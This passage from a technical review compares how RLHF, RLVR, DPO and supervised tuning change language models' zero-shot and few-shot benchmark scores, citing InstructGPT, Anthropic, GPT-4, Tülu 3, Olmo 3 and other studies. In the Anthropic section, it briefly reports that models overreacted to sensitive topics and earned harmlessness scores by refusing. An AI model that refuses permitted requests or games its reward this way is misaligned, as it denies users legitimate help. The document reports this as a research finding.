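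Without examples in the prompt, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical output, so a few-shot prompt might also have provided part of the gain in single-attempt scores from RLVR. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly improved formatting. It also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, raising accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%.

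The two-answer example suggests why the limit exists. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, so the model has no correct answer to learn from when it never solves a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument about standard RLVR, but proposes that a suitable training curriculum can overcome the limit. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions avoids this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that it could extend the range of problems a model solved.

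In one clear case, reinforcement learning also went further. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never fully solved in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 training puzzles, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. This shows that training can overcome a score of zero in 128 attempts, but the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with a base model, because this model had already been through post-training. The training scheme was also designed for one kind of puzzle, so the result is weak evidence that RLHF, which rewards answers people prefer, would have a similar effect.

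## Does RLHF itself raise zero-shot scores?

RLHF makes people much more likely to prefer a model's answers to instructions given without examples, but its effect on benchmark scores is smaller and less consistent. InstructGPT's average zero-shot score on eight public tests was slightly below GPT-3's, while Anthropic's larger models improved with RLHF. In open models released since 2024, preference training and RLVR have raised most zero-shot scores, although the preferences came largely from models rather than people.

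### What raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors to compare its answers with those of other models. The prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

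A good prompt could provide part of this advantage. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix before each instruction, InstructGPT's share of the preferences fell to 71%. Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying prefixes, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. They used the same prefix for every prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the 71% doesn't measure how InstructGPT compares with a GPT-3 that has seen solved examples of the customer's own task.

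Overall, GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with the prefix, then the model with supervised tuning, then the models with RLHF. Plain PPO and PPO-ptx, the variant that keeps training on ordinary text, did about equally well. The comparison with the supervised model comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF, and there the contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time.

Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of RLHF, because reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model than the one tested. The tested model had trained for 16 passes through the contractors' answers, while the starting model had trained for only two, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. OpenAI had chosen the 16-pass model for its high reward-model score, so raters would probably have preferred it to the two-pass model. If so, the 73% does not exaggerate the effect of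 RLHF.

The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections. On the customers' prompts, both models did about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to what customers asked for, since only about 18% of requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The supervised model, which was tuned on the contractors' answers without RLHF, also beat both models, so much of this result comes from the choice of training data rather than from RLHF.

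Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, because the original test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written those for an earlier version of InstructGPT, mostly as instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. The results changed little with the GPT-3 prompts, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of one group.

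Preferences reflect tone and style as well as correctness, so a preference rate doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. Some of InstructGPT's advantage was in substance, though. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarising, it made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### InstructGPT's benchmark scores

Ouyang and colleagues ran the same models on public benchmarks, with and without examples. For the 175-billion-parameter versions, the table lists the zero-shot score and then the few-shot score. The first four tests are scored by percentage of correct answers, the three reading tests by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and translation by BLEU.

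| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 74.0 / 79.8 | 65.4 / 77.9 | 68.3 / 65.4 | 73.1 / 78.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.3 / 61.4 | 57.0 / 70.0 | 70.4 / 71.1 | 66.8 / 76.5 |
| SST (sentiment) | 89.8 / 94.4 | 90.7 / 93.6 | 92.0 / 94.4 | 90.0 / 93.8 |
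| QuAC (reading, in a dialogue) | 42.6 / 45.4 | 45.2 / 48.8 | 34.5 / 36.0 | 41.6 / 47.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| Average | 58.9 / 63.1 | 55.5 / 62.6 | 52.6 / 56.1 | 57.7 / 64.8 |
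| Average gap | 4.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The averages and gaps in the last two rows do not appear in the paper. They are simple means of the eight unrounded results, and they are only a rough guide because they mix three metrics.

On these figures, RLHF did not close the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. InstructGPT's zero-shot average was 1.2 points below GPT-3's and its few-shot average was 1.6 points above, so the gap grew from 4.2 to 7.1 points. Compared with the supervised model, InstructGPT gained about 2 points in both settings, and the gap stayed the same. Plain PPO had the smallest gap, 3.6 points, but only because both averages fell and the few-shot average fell further.

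The averages depend heavily on DROP. Without it, InstructGPT's zero-shot average would be 63.8 and GPT-3's 63.4, so RLHF seems to have lowered the score only when DROP is included. Even without DROP, the gap would have grown from 3.7 to 5.5 points.

GPT-3's own gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores is small here, probably because of the prompts. The translation prompt had an instruction and labelled the two sentences "French:" and "English:", much like the simple colon prompt from Reynolds and McDonell. With it, GPT-3 scored 38.9 zero-shot and 39.9 with 15 examples, whereas Brown and colleagues had reported a gap of 18 points on a similar test. The zero-shot prompts for QuAC and SQuADv2 could also include earlier questions about the same passage with their answers. RLHF should help most when a model doesn't attempt the task, and with these prompts GPT-3 mostly did attempt it before any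 further training.

The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a test that is closer to what the raters rewarded and asks questions that invite common misconceptions. With an instruction to answer carefully and no sample questions, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 22.6% of the time. Supervised tuning raised this to only 25.7%, but plain PPO reached 38.2% and InstructGPT 49.4%.

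### Why RTE rose and DROP fell

RTE tests whether a model can tell if a statement reasonably follows from a passage. Without examples, GPT-3 answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, not far above guessing, and supervised tuning barely changed this. Plain PPO scored 70.4% and InstructGPT 66.8%. The test has only 277 questions, but InstructGPT answered 29 more correctly than GPT-3, which is unlikely to be chance. Among the 6-billion-parameter models, InstructGPT also outscored GPT-3, 65.7% to 61.7%, while the supervised model scored 51.6%.

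The software compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so no model could lose points by going off-task. RLHF probably changed how the model chose between the two words. The model may have got better at applying the question to the passage, or it may have stopped favouring one answer, and we can't tell which from the scores. The supervised model already had some of this ability, since it reached 70.0% with 15 examples, almost exactly what plain PPO scored with none.

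On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 zero-shot and InstructGPT scored 15.2, but the supervised model in the table, which had no reinforcement learning, scored only 15.8. With examples from four other passages, the supervised model scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3. It evidently could still answer the questions, so its low zero-shot score was most likely due to the form of its answers.

F1 penalises extra words. In OpenAI's sample question, a passage gives a city's population by age, the question asks which age group is the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44". All three reference words are there, so recall is 1, but they are only 3 of the 12 words in the answer, so precision is 0.25. Then

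F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40

and a correct answer earns less than half the credit. Contractors asked to write helpful answers would often write such sentences, and a model trained on them would do the same until examples showed that the test wants three words. Ouyang and colleagues did not report the length of the outputs, so this remains an inference.

Later results make it more plausible. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested post-trained models from several developers on DROP with three examples in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scored 34.2 and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 77.0, a much larger gap than on most of the other tests. They attributed many of the lowest scores in their comparison to models that did not follow the required format or repeated themselves.

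### The alignment tax and attempts to reduce it

Format does not explain every loss. Plain PPO scored more than 20 points below GPT-3 on zero-shot SQuADv2 and almost 15 points below it on zero-shot translation. Adding examples to the prompt did not eliminate these gaps. With 15 sample translations, plain PPO scored 26.6 and GPT-3 scored 39.9. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" because they result from training a model to do what people want. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that had not been trained this way.

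To counter the drop in scores from plain PPO, PPO-ptx also trained the model on GPT-3's original training text, using eight passages for each training episode. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered most of the drop on SQuADv2 and translation. Raters liked it about as much as the model trained with plain PPO.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Even when they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Measuring the drift from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model made little difference. The remedy probably fell short because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. A model can stay close to its starting point on those and still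 change on French sentences or encyclopedia passages, which the original training text covers directly.

The extra text doubled the training time, though all of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning still took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. It also only delayed some of the loss in scores. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

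### Anthropic's models improved

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found almost the reverse. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters using two kinds of human comparison. For helpfulness, people talked with a model and chose the better of two replies at each step. For harmlessness, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained a single preference model on both sets of comparisons and used its scores as the reward.

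They compared the results with the original base models on seven tests: MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two sets of ARC science questions and TriviaQA. RLHF lowered the small models' average score, which they called a severe "alignment tax". At 13 and 52 billion parameters, however, it raised zero-shot scores on every test except TriviaQA, while average few-shot performance stayed about the same. They called this an "alignment bonus". The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores therefore narrowed in these larger models because zero-shot performance improved.

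Bai and colleagues also applied the same RLHF training to models that had already been tuned on computer code. The models got better at a programming test even though the RLHF stage contained no code. The researchers suggest that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

Some drawbacks of the training did not show up in the benchmarks. Models from an earlier version overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Models could easily earn a good harmlessness score by refusing, and the data had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

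### Why the two results differ

Bai and colleagues attributed the difference between their small and large models to model size. They thought the source of the feedback might also matter, because people had given it on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller models were learning from replies unlike their own. But size can't explain why Anthropic's results differ from OpenAI's, because InstructGPT showed the opposite trend. On the eight tests in the table, InstructGPT's zero-shot average was 3.1 points above GPT-3's at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.4 above at 6 billion and 1.2 below at 175 billion. Plain PPO left the average unchanged at the two smaller sizes and lowered it by 6.4 points at the largest.

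The choice of tests explains more of the difference. Five of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple-choice, and the software picks the most probable listed answer. OpenAI scored three of its eight tests this way: HellaSwag, RTE and SST. On those three, the zero-shot average at 175 billion parameters rose from 74.7 for GPT-3 to 79.2 for InstructGPT, mostly because of RTE. On the other five, where the model had to write its answer, the average fell from 49.5 to 44.8. TriviaQA, the exception in Anthropic's results, also asks for a written answer. LAMBADA fits the pattern less well, because it asks for a missing word and its score still improved.

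The scoring method can also put RLHF models at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning narrows the range of text a model is likely to write, so a rigid test may compare several answers that the model would never give. When they asked models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a", the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to use a gendered word. Comparing the probabilities of two such unlikely words would mostly measure noise. In multiple-choice questions, listing the options in the prompt helped large models and hurt small ones, which made some scores jump suddenly with size. But the base models were tested with the same layout, so it can't explain the whole difference between them and the RLHF models.

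The choice of tests cannot fully explain the groups' different results, because both used HellaSwag. Plain PPO lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model on it from 78.1% to 74.3%, while RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic did not mix ordinary text into its reinforcement learning, so doing so is not always necessary to avoid a drop in scores. Anthropic also used a small KL penalty, but the two companies' penalties are hard to compare directly because their rewards had different scales.

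OpenAI and Anthropic also started reinforcement learning from different kinds of models. OpenAI started from a model with two passes of supervised tuning, whose scores are not in the table because the supervised column is for the 16-pass model. Anthropic skipped supervised tuning and used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Half of the distillation text came from the original training data, and the other half was questions and highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The Stack Exchange text may itself have improved question answering. Bai and colleagues compared the finished models with the base models, so their benchmark results can't show how much of the bonus came from distillation and how much from RLHF.

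### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of a large set of school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's ability.

The prompts contained solved examples with explanations, so the comparison is evidence about few-shot performance. It shows that RLHF changed little about what GPT-4 could do with a well-designed prompt. The base model's zero-shot score could still have been much lower. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. It also gave no scores for a supervised version, which would be needed to isolate the effect of RLHF.

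### Stage by stage in open models

Developers of open models have since published scores from after each stage of post-training. Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for a newer family. Both projects used supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly automatic checks. Olmo 3 comes in a "Think" version, which writes out long reasoning before its answer, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly.

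| Model and test | Examples | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, MMLU | 0 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, BIG-Bench Hard | 3 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B, MATH | 4 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B, PopQA (factual recall) | 15 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, MMLU | 0 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, BIG-Bench Hard | 0 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
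| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, MATH | 0 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, PopQA | 0 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in chat) | 0 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO raised most of these scores, with or without examples in the prompt. Tülu 3's zero-shot MMLU score rose by 4.4 points and its four-shot MATH score by 8.6. Neither set of results can show whether the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores changed, because each test uses a fixed number of examples. Both sets also lack a base-model score under the same conditions, so the contribution of supervised tuning remains unknown.

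The last stage affected scores more selectively. In Olmo 3.1 Instruct it almost doubled the score on AIME but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of chat answers, by nearly 10 points. In Tülu 3 70B it changed little. The smaller Tülu 3 8B gained 3.3 points on school mathematics with eight examples in the prompt, from 84.3% to 87.6%. Both groups had trained on mathematics problems and on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, so the gains were mostly on the kinds of tasks that were rewarded. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the developers of OLMo 2, the previous generation, trained their 32-billion-parameter model on the same kinds of problems specifically to raise its scores on them.

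Much of the improvement in Olmo 3.1 Instruct may also be a recovery of earlier performance. Its supervised stage started from the supervised Think model, which scored 95.6% on MATH with its long reasoning. Further tuning on short, direct answers lowered the score to 74.4%. The two later stages raised it to 93.4%, perhaps partly by getting the model to write out more of its working again.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested the stages in different combinations, using the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Its average on ten zero-shot tests was as follows:

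| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 70.1 |
| Supervised tuning and DPO | 72.7 |
| Supervised tuning and RLVR | 71.9 |
| Supervised tuning, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO and RLVR each helped without the other, and together they helped most. The differences are modest, and each figure comes from a single run. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, repeated runs of the same model typically differed by about 1.5 points. The two stages had opposite effects on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints. DPO lowered the score from 77.9% to 75.9%, while RLVR without DPO raised it to 82.8%.

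Lambert and colleagues used synthetic preference data, so the DPO results are not evidence about human feedback. For the Olmo 3 Think models, the preferred answer in each pair came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. DPO could therefore be passing on some of the larger model's ability.

An experiment on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that imitation is not the main reason for the gain. Further supervised tuning on the large model's answers alone lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the small model's raised it to 72.9. The model therefore learned something from the contrast with bad answers that it did not learn from good answers alone. RLHF also uses rejected answers, so it could benefit in the same way. However, the researchers chose rejected answers that were much worse, whereas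 human raters often compare answers of similar quality.

A smaller experiment suggests that DPO's effect depends on the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the supervised version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on several preference datasets. With Tülu 3's data, zero-shot TruthfulQA rose from 42.1 to 44.4, 25-shot ARC rose from 38.1 to 43.6, and most other scores rose by about a point. With a code preference dataset, MMLU and TruthfulQA scores fell slightly.

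The newer pipelines also show an alignment tax, though usually on different tests. Tülu 3 70B lost about 2 points on PopQA and 3 on DROP during DPO, and its average on six safety tests fell from 94.4 to 89.0. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on instructions with checkable constraints, the model's chat quality declined as its IFEval score rose. They addressed this by mixing mathematics, code, constrained instructions and general chat in the same run, with another model rating the chat answers. Mixed training earned lower rewards in each area than training on that area alone, but it reached similar IFEval scores and kept chat quality high.

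## Does post-training weaken learning from examples?

On familiar tasks, such as exam questions, post-trained models generally score at least as well with few-shot prompts as their base models do. They often do worse when the examples contain information the models could not have learned in training, such as one person's opinions, and they are far too confident in their answers. Few studies isolate the effect of RLHF, and the best stage-by-stage comparison suggests that supervised tuning already causes part of the damage.

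### The claim about GPT-3.5

A blog post by Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) about OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models popularized the idea that post-training trades learning from examples for zero-shot ability. They traced several of these models to code-davinci-002. They thought supervised tuning had turned it into text-davinci-002, which was better at zero-shot tasks but worse at learning from examples. In their view, RLHF had also produced two models from code-davinci-002. These were text-davinci-003, which had recovered some of the lost ability and was even better at zero-shot tasks, and ChatGPT, which had lost nearly all of its in-context learning in exchange for following conversations better.

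The post, which another website republished as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), offers little evidence for these comparisons. Fu and colleagues noted that many papers had reported their best benchmark results with code-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were less than a month old, and ChatGPT had no API, so it was hard to benchmark. The comparisons among the three tuned models therefore relied on users' impressions, and Fu and colleagues called them "not very statistically strict". Their main observation about ChatGPT was that examples seemed to affect its answers less than text-davinci-003's. That would also happen if ChatGPT could already do the tasks from an instruction alone.

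It is also unclear whether the comparison starts from a base model. The post calls code-davinci-002 the base model in one place, but elsewhere says that OpenAI had very likely tuned it on instructions. If so, the comparison is between two tuned models.

Even if the observations are right, they don't show that RLHF caused the loss. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, which is often mistaken for an RLHF model, by supervised tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that people had rated highly. It used a reward model and PPO only for text-davinci-003. Human judgments influenced both models, but the one that reportedly lost more in-context learning had no reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-003 did better because OpenAI had mixed ordinary text into its training. This fits the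 InstructGPT results, in which PPO lowered the average few-shot score unless training also included ordinary text.

### Familiar abilities and new information

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of examples. In "capability elicitation", examples bring out something the model can already do, such as translation. "In-context steerability" is the ability to override prior expectations and follow new information in the prompt, as a model must do to write emails in a particular user's style. The distinction resembles the one between task recognition and task learning, but steerability also requires an appropriate degree of uncertainty. For example, a person's answers to ten survey questions make some answers to an eleventh more likely, but they don't determine which one the person will give.

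To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks in which several answers are reasonable, such as predicting one person's survey answers, continuing a series of random numbers and writing poems in a given format. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a task description and as many examples as fitted into 1,024 tokens, and the scores are averages over every number of examples from one upwards. They used one prompt format for the base models but tried three for the post-trained models and took the best result, which favours the post-trained models.

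The table shows the number of comparisons, each covering one model family on one task. In the first and last rows, the published counts add up to one less than the total.

| Test | Comparisons | Worse after post-training | No significant difference | Better after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, probability of free-text answers | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
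| General ability, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Two of the seven gains in the first row were on predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. The last row covers eight ordinary benchmarks, tested in the same way. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that post-trained models can still use examples to bring out general abilities. The scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the comparison has no zero-shot condition to show whether the models could have scored as well without the examples.

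### How large is the loss?

The counts show how often performance fell, but not by how much. Sorensen and colleagues also report loss, the average of −log P(correct answer), which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. These are some of the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Predicting one person's… | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Loss, base | Loss, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
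| answers in the World Values Survey | 42.1 | 40.4 | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| judgments of which numbers fit a pattern | 64.3 | 65.6 | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| preferences between chatbot answers | 38.0 | 44.6 | 1.62 | 4.94 |

On the survey, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to below 2%. A model that is right 40% of the time can only do this badly if it is almost certain of many wrong answers. The average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 to 22 percentage points.

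The table's tasks are among five multiple-choice tasks that the researchers held out to test their remedy. The unweighted average accuracy across all five tasks and all three model families is 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the post-trained ones, so the damage on these tasks was almost entirely to the models' confidence. That makes little difference to someone who only wants the most likely answer, but it badly distorts estimates of how opinion divides. Overconfidence cannot explain all the damage, since accuracy fell significantly in 35 comparisons across the full collection.

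The harm also varied by model family. On the multiple-choice tasks, loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen but in only 11 of 25 for Llama.

### The effect of a strong prior

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models very strong expectations, train them too heavily on tasks with one correct answer, or overfit them to particular benchmarks. They did not test these explanations, but the Bayesian calculation for product reviews shows how the first could work. There, each solved example was four times as likely if the task was topic rather than sentiment classification, and two examples raised the probability of topic from 0.4 to 0.91. Now suppose that post-training has made the model 99% sure that a review calls for sentiment classification. After the same two examples,

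p(topic | prompt) = (0.01 × 4²) / (0.01 × 4² + 0.99 × 1²) = 0.16 / 1.15 ≈ 0.14

The probability of answering "electronics" for the laptop review would fall from 0.82 to about 0.13. Each example still counts as much as before, but the model needs more of them. The probability of the topic task reaches 0.39 with three examples, 0.72 with four and 0.91 with five. On this account, post-training delays learning from examples without removing the ability, and an instruction naming the right task could make up for the delay.

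Post-training could instead reduce the effect of each example. If each example were only 1.5 times as likely under the topic task, two examples would raise the original prior of 0.4 to 0.60. The learning curve would then differ from the one produced by a strong prior, because the odds would grow more slowly with each example, rather than starting lower and still multiplying by four. Averaging scores over all numbers of examples hides this difference.

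### Training a model to use examples

Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, normally starts from a base model. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many inputs and outputs in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. It can then learn from the earlier outputs to predict each later one better. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. Training makes one pass through about 39,000 sequences.

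On tasks from data sources not used in training, the method lowered multiple-choice loss relative to the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose in three, fell in two and stayed about the same in the rest. The method therefore mainly improved the models' probabilities, and the base models were already hard to beat. On general ability tests, the resulting models scored about as well as the base models and generally below the usual post-trained versions, so the method does not combine the advantages of both.

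In one variant, the researchers started from the post-trained weights instead, and Spectrum Tuning worked nearly as well. It reduced the post-trained models' average multiple-choice loss from 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum Tuning models to 1.08 times. Post-training had evidently not permanently damaged steerability, since a fairly short period of further training restored most of it.

The researchers also asked each model for 100 outputs on 22 open-ended tasks whose answers a program could check. They counted the different valid answers:

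| Model | Description only | Description and three examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 38.4 |
| Post-trained | 11.7 | 20.7 | 9.0 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 | 12.5 |

Post-training cut the gap by 29.4 answers, mostly because the few-shot count more than halved. The post-trained models could still do the tasks, since more than 70% of their outputs were valid even without examples. They produced fewer different answers because they repeated the same ones, which is a loss for someone who wants a varied list.

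### Which weight changes harm few-shot learning?

Supervised tuning could also harm few-shot learning more directly. Lee and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that compares the new input with the examples in the prompt. Tuning all the network's weights on zero-shot prompts removes this comparison, because nothing in training on prompts without examples preserves it. The query and key matrices make the comparison, so tuning only the value matrix leaves it intact.

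If value-only tuning leaves the original weight on the examples' answers unchanged, the prediction approaches

θ·x + θ₀·x/(d + 4)

as the number of examples grows. Here θ is the task shown in the examples, θ₀ is the tuned task, x is the new input and d is the number of values in each input. The first term is the correct answer, and the second is a small remnant of the tuned task. With five values per input, the remnant is one-ninth of what the tuned task would predict.

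The table gives the theoretical errors for d = 5. An error of 0 means the network predicts as well as the noise in the data allows, and an error of 1 is what it would get by always predicting zero. In the opposite task, every correct answer has its sign reversed, much like flipped labels.

| Training | Zero-shot, tuned task | Many examples, tuned task | Many examples, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
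| Before tuning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot prompts | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot prompts | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Freezing the comparison reduces zero-shot accuracy somewhat, though the reduction shrinks as d grows. Adding few-shot prompts to the tuning removes the remaining error on the tuned task by making the network rely slightly less on the examples' answers. That adjustment is wrong for other tasks, so the error on the opposite task rises.

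The experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only partly supports the theory. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 training questions with written reasoning and added small trainable matrices to the attention layers, so "all weights" here means the query, key and value matrices.

| Tuning | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | Gap | Science and mathematics, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 6.5 | 71.8 |
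| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | −3.2 | 66.7 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | −2.5 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with few-shot prompts | 69.6 | 68.4 | −1.3 | 65.3 |

Value-only tuning almost fully preserved seven-shot accuracy in science and mathematics. In the humanities, accuracy still fell by 2.4 points, compared with 4.1 for tuning all three. The whole test had 1,000 questions across four subject groups, so the difference between those two losses comes from only a handful of questions.

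Value-only tuning also lowered zero-shot accuracy in science and mathematics by 5.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for tuning all three types of matrix. Adding few-shot prompts increased the drop from value-only tuning to 18.4 points. Tuning only the key matrices lowered accuracy on the seven-shot humanities test by 1.1 points, less than value-only tuning did, but it also brought a smaller zero-shot gain.

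Lee and colleagues then tested the model on a task it was unlikely to have seen, choosing the range that contained a question's word count. Before tuning, the model scored 26.7% without examples, close to chance. With seven examples, it scored 47.8% after value-only tuning and 46.6% after tuning all three. Even after tuning all three, the model had apparently kept much of its ability to learn from examples, whereas the one-layer theory predicts complete failure. The researchers treat these experiments as illustrative, partly because Qwen had already been through post-training. The experiments used supervised tuning on a narrow subject, so they are not direct evidence about RLHF.

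### Forgotten knowledge

Few-shot scores could also fall because a model has lost knowledge, even if it uses examples as well as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for such losses by comparing answers to each question in 12 benchmarks before and after post-training. They counted an answer as forgotten if it went from right to wrong, and as gained if it went from wrong to right. They then subtracted the number of changes expected from lucky guesses.

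After instruction tuning, 8.2% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers had changed from right to wrong and 11.0% from wrong to right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 10.8% and 11.4%, so its average score barely changed even though about a fifth of its answers did. In mathematics, 7.3% of Llama's answers changed from right to wrong and 19.3% from wrong to right. In the "culture" category, the figures were 25.3% and 3.9%, but that category contains only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations.

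These figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models lost. The base models generally received few-shot prompts, to teach them the answer format, while the post-trained models answered zero-shot. Examples might have helped the post-trained models recover some of the forgotten answers. Harmon and colleagues caution that a forgotten answer may still be in the model.

They also grouped supervised tuning and reinforcement learning together when analyzing reasoning models, because the two had similar effects. Forgetting varied widely. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised tuning on mathematics, forgot 28.8%, while INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, forgot 1.3%. INTELLECT-2 also gained only 1.4% and seems to have changed very little, so this difference does not show that reinforcement learning is safer.

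### RLHF or any fine-tuning?

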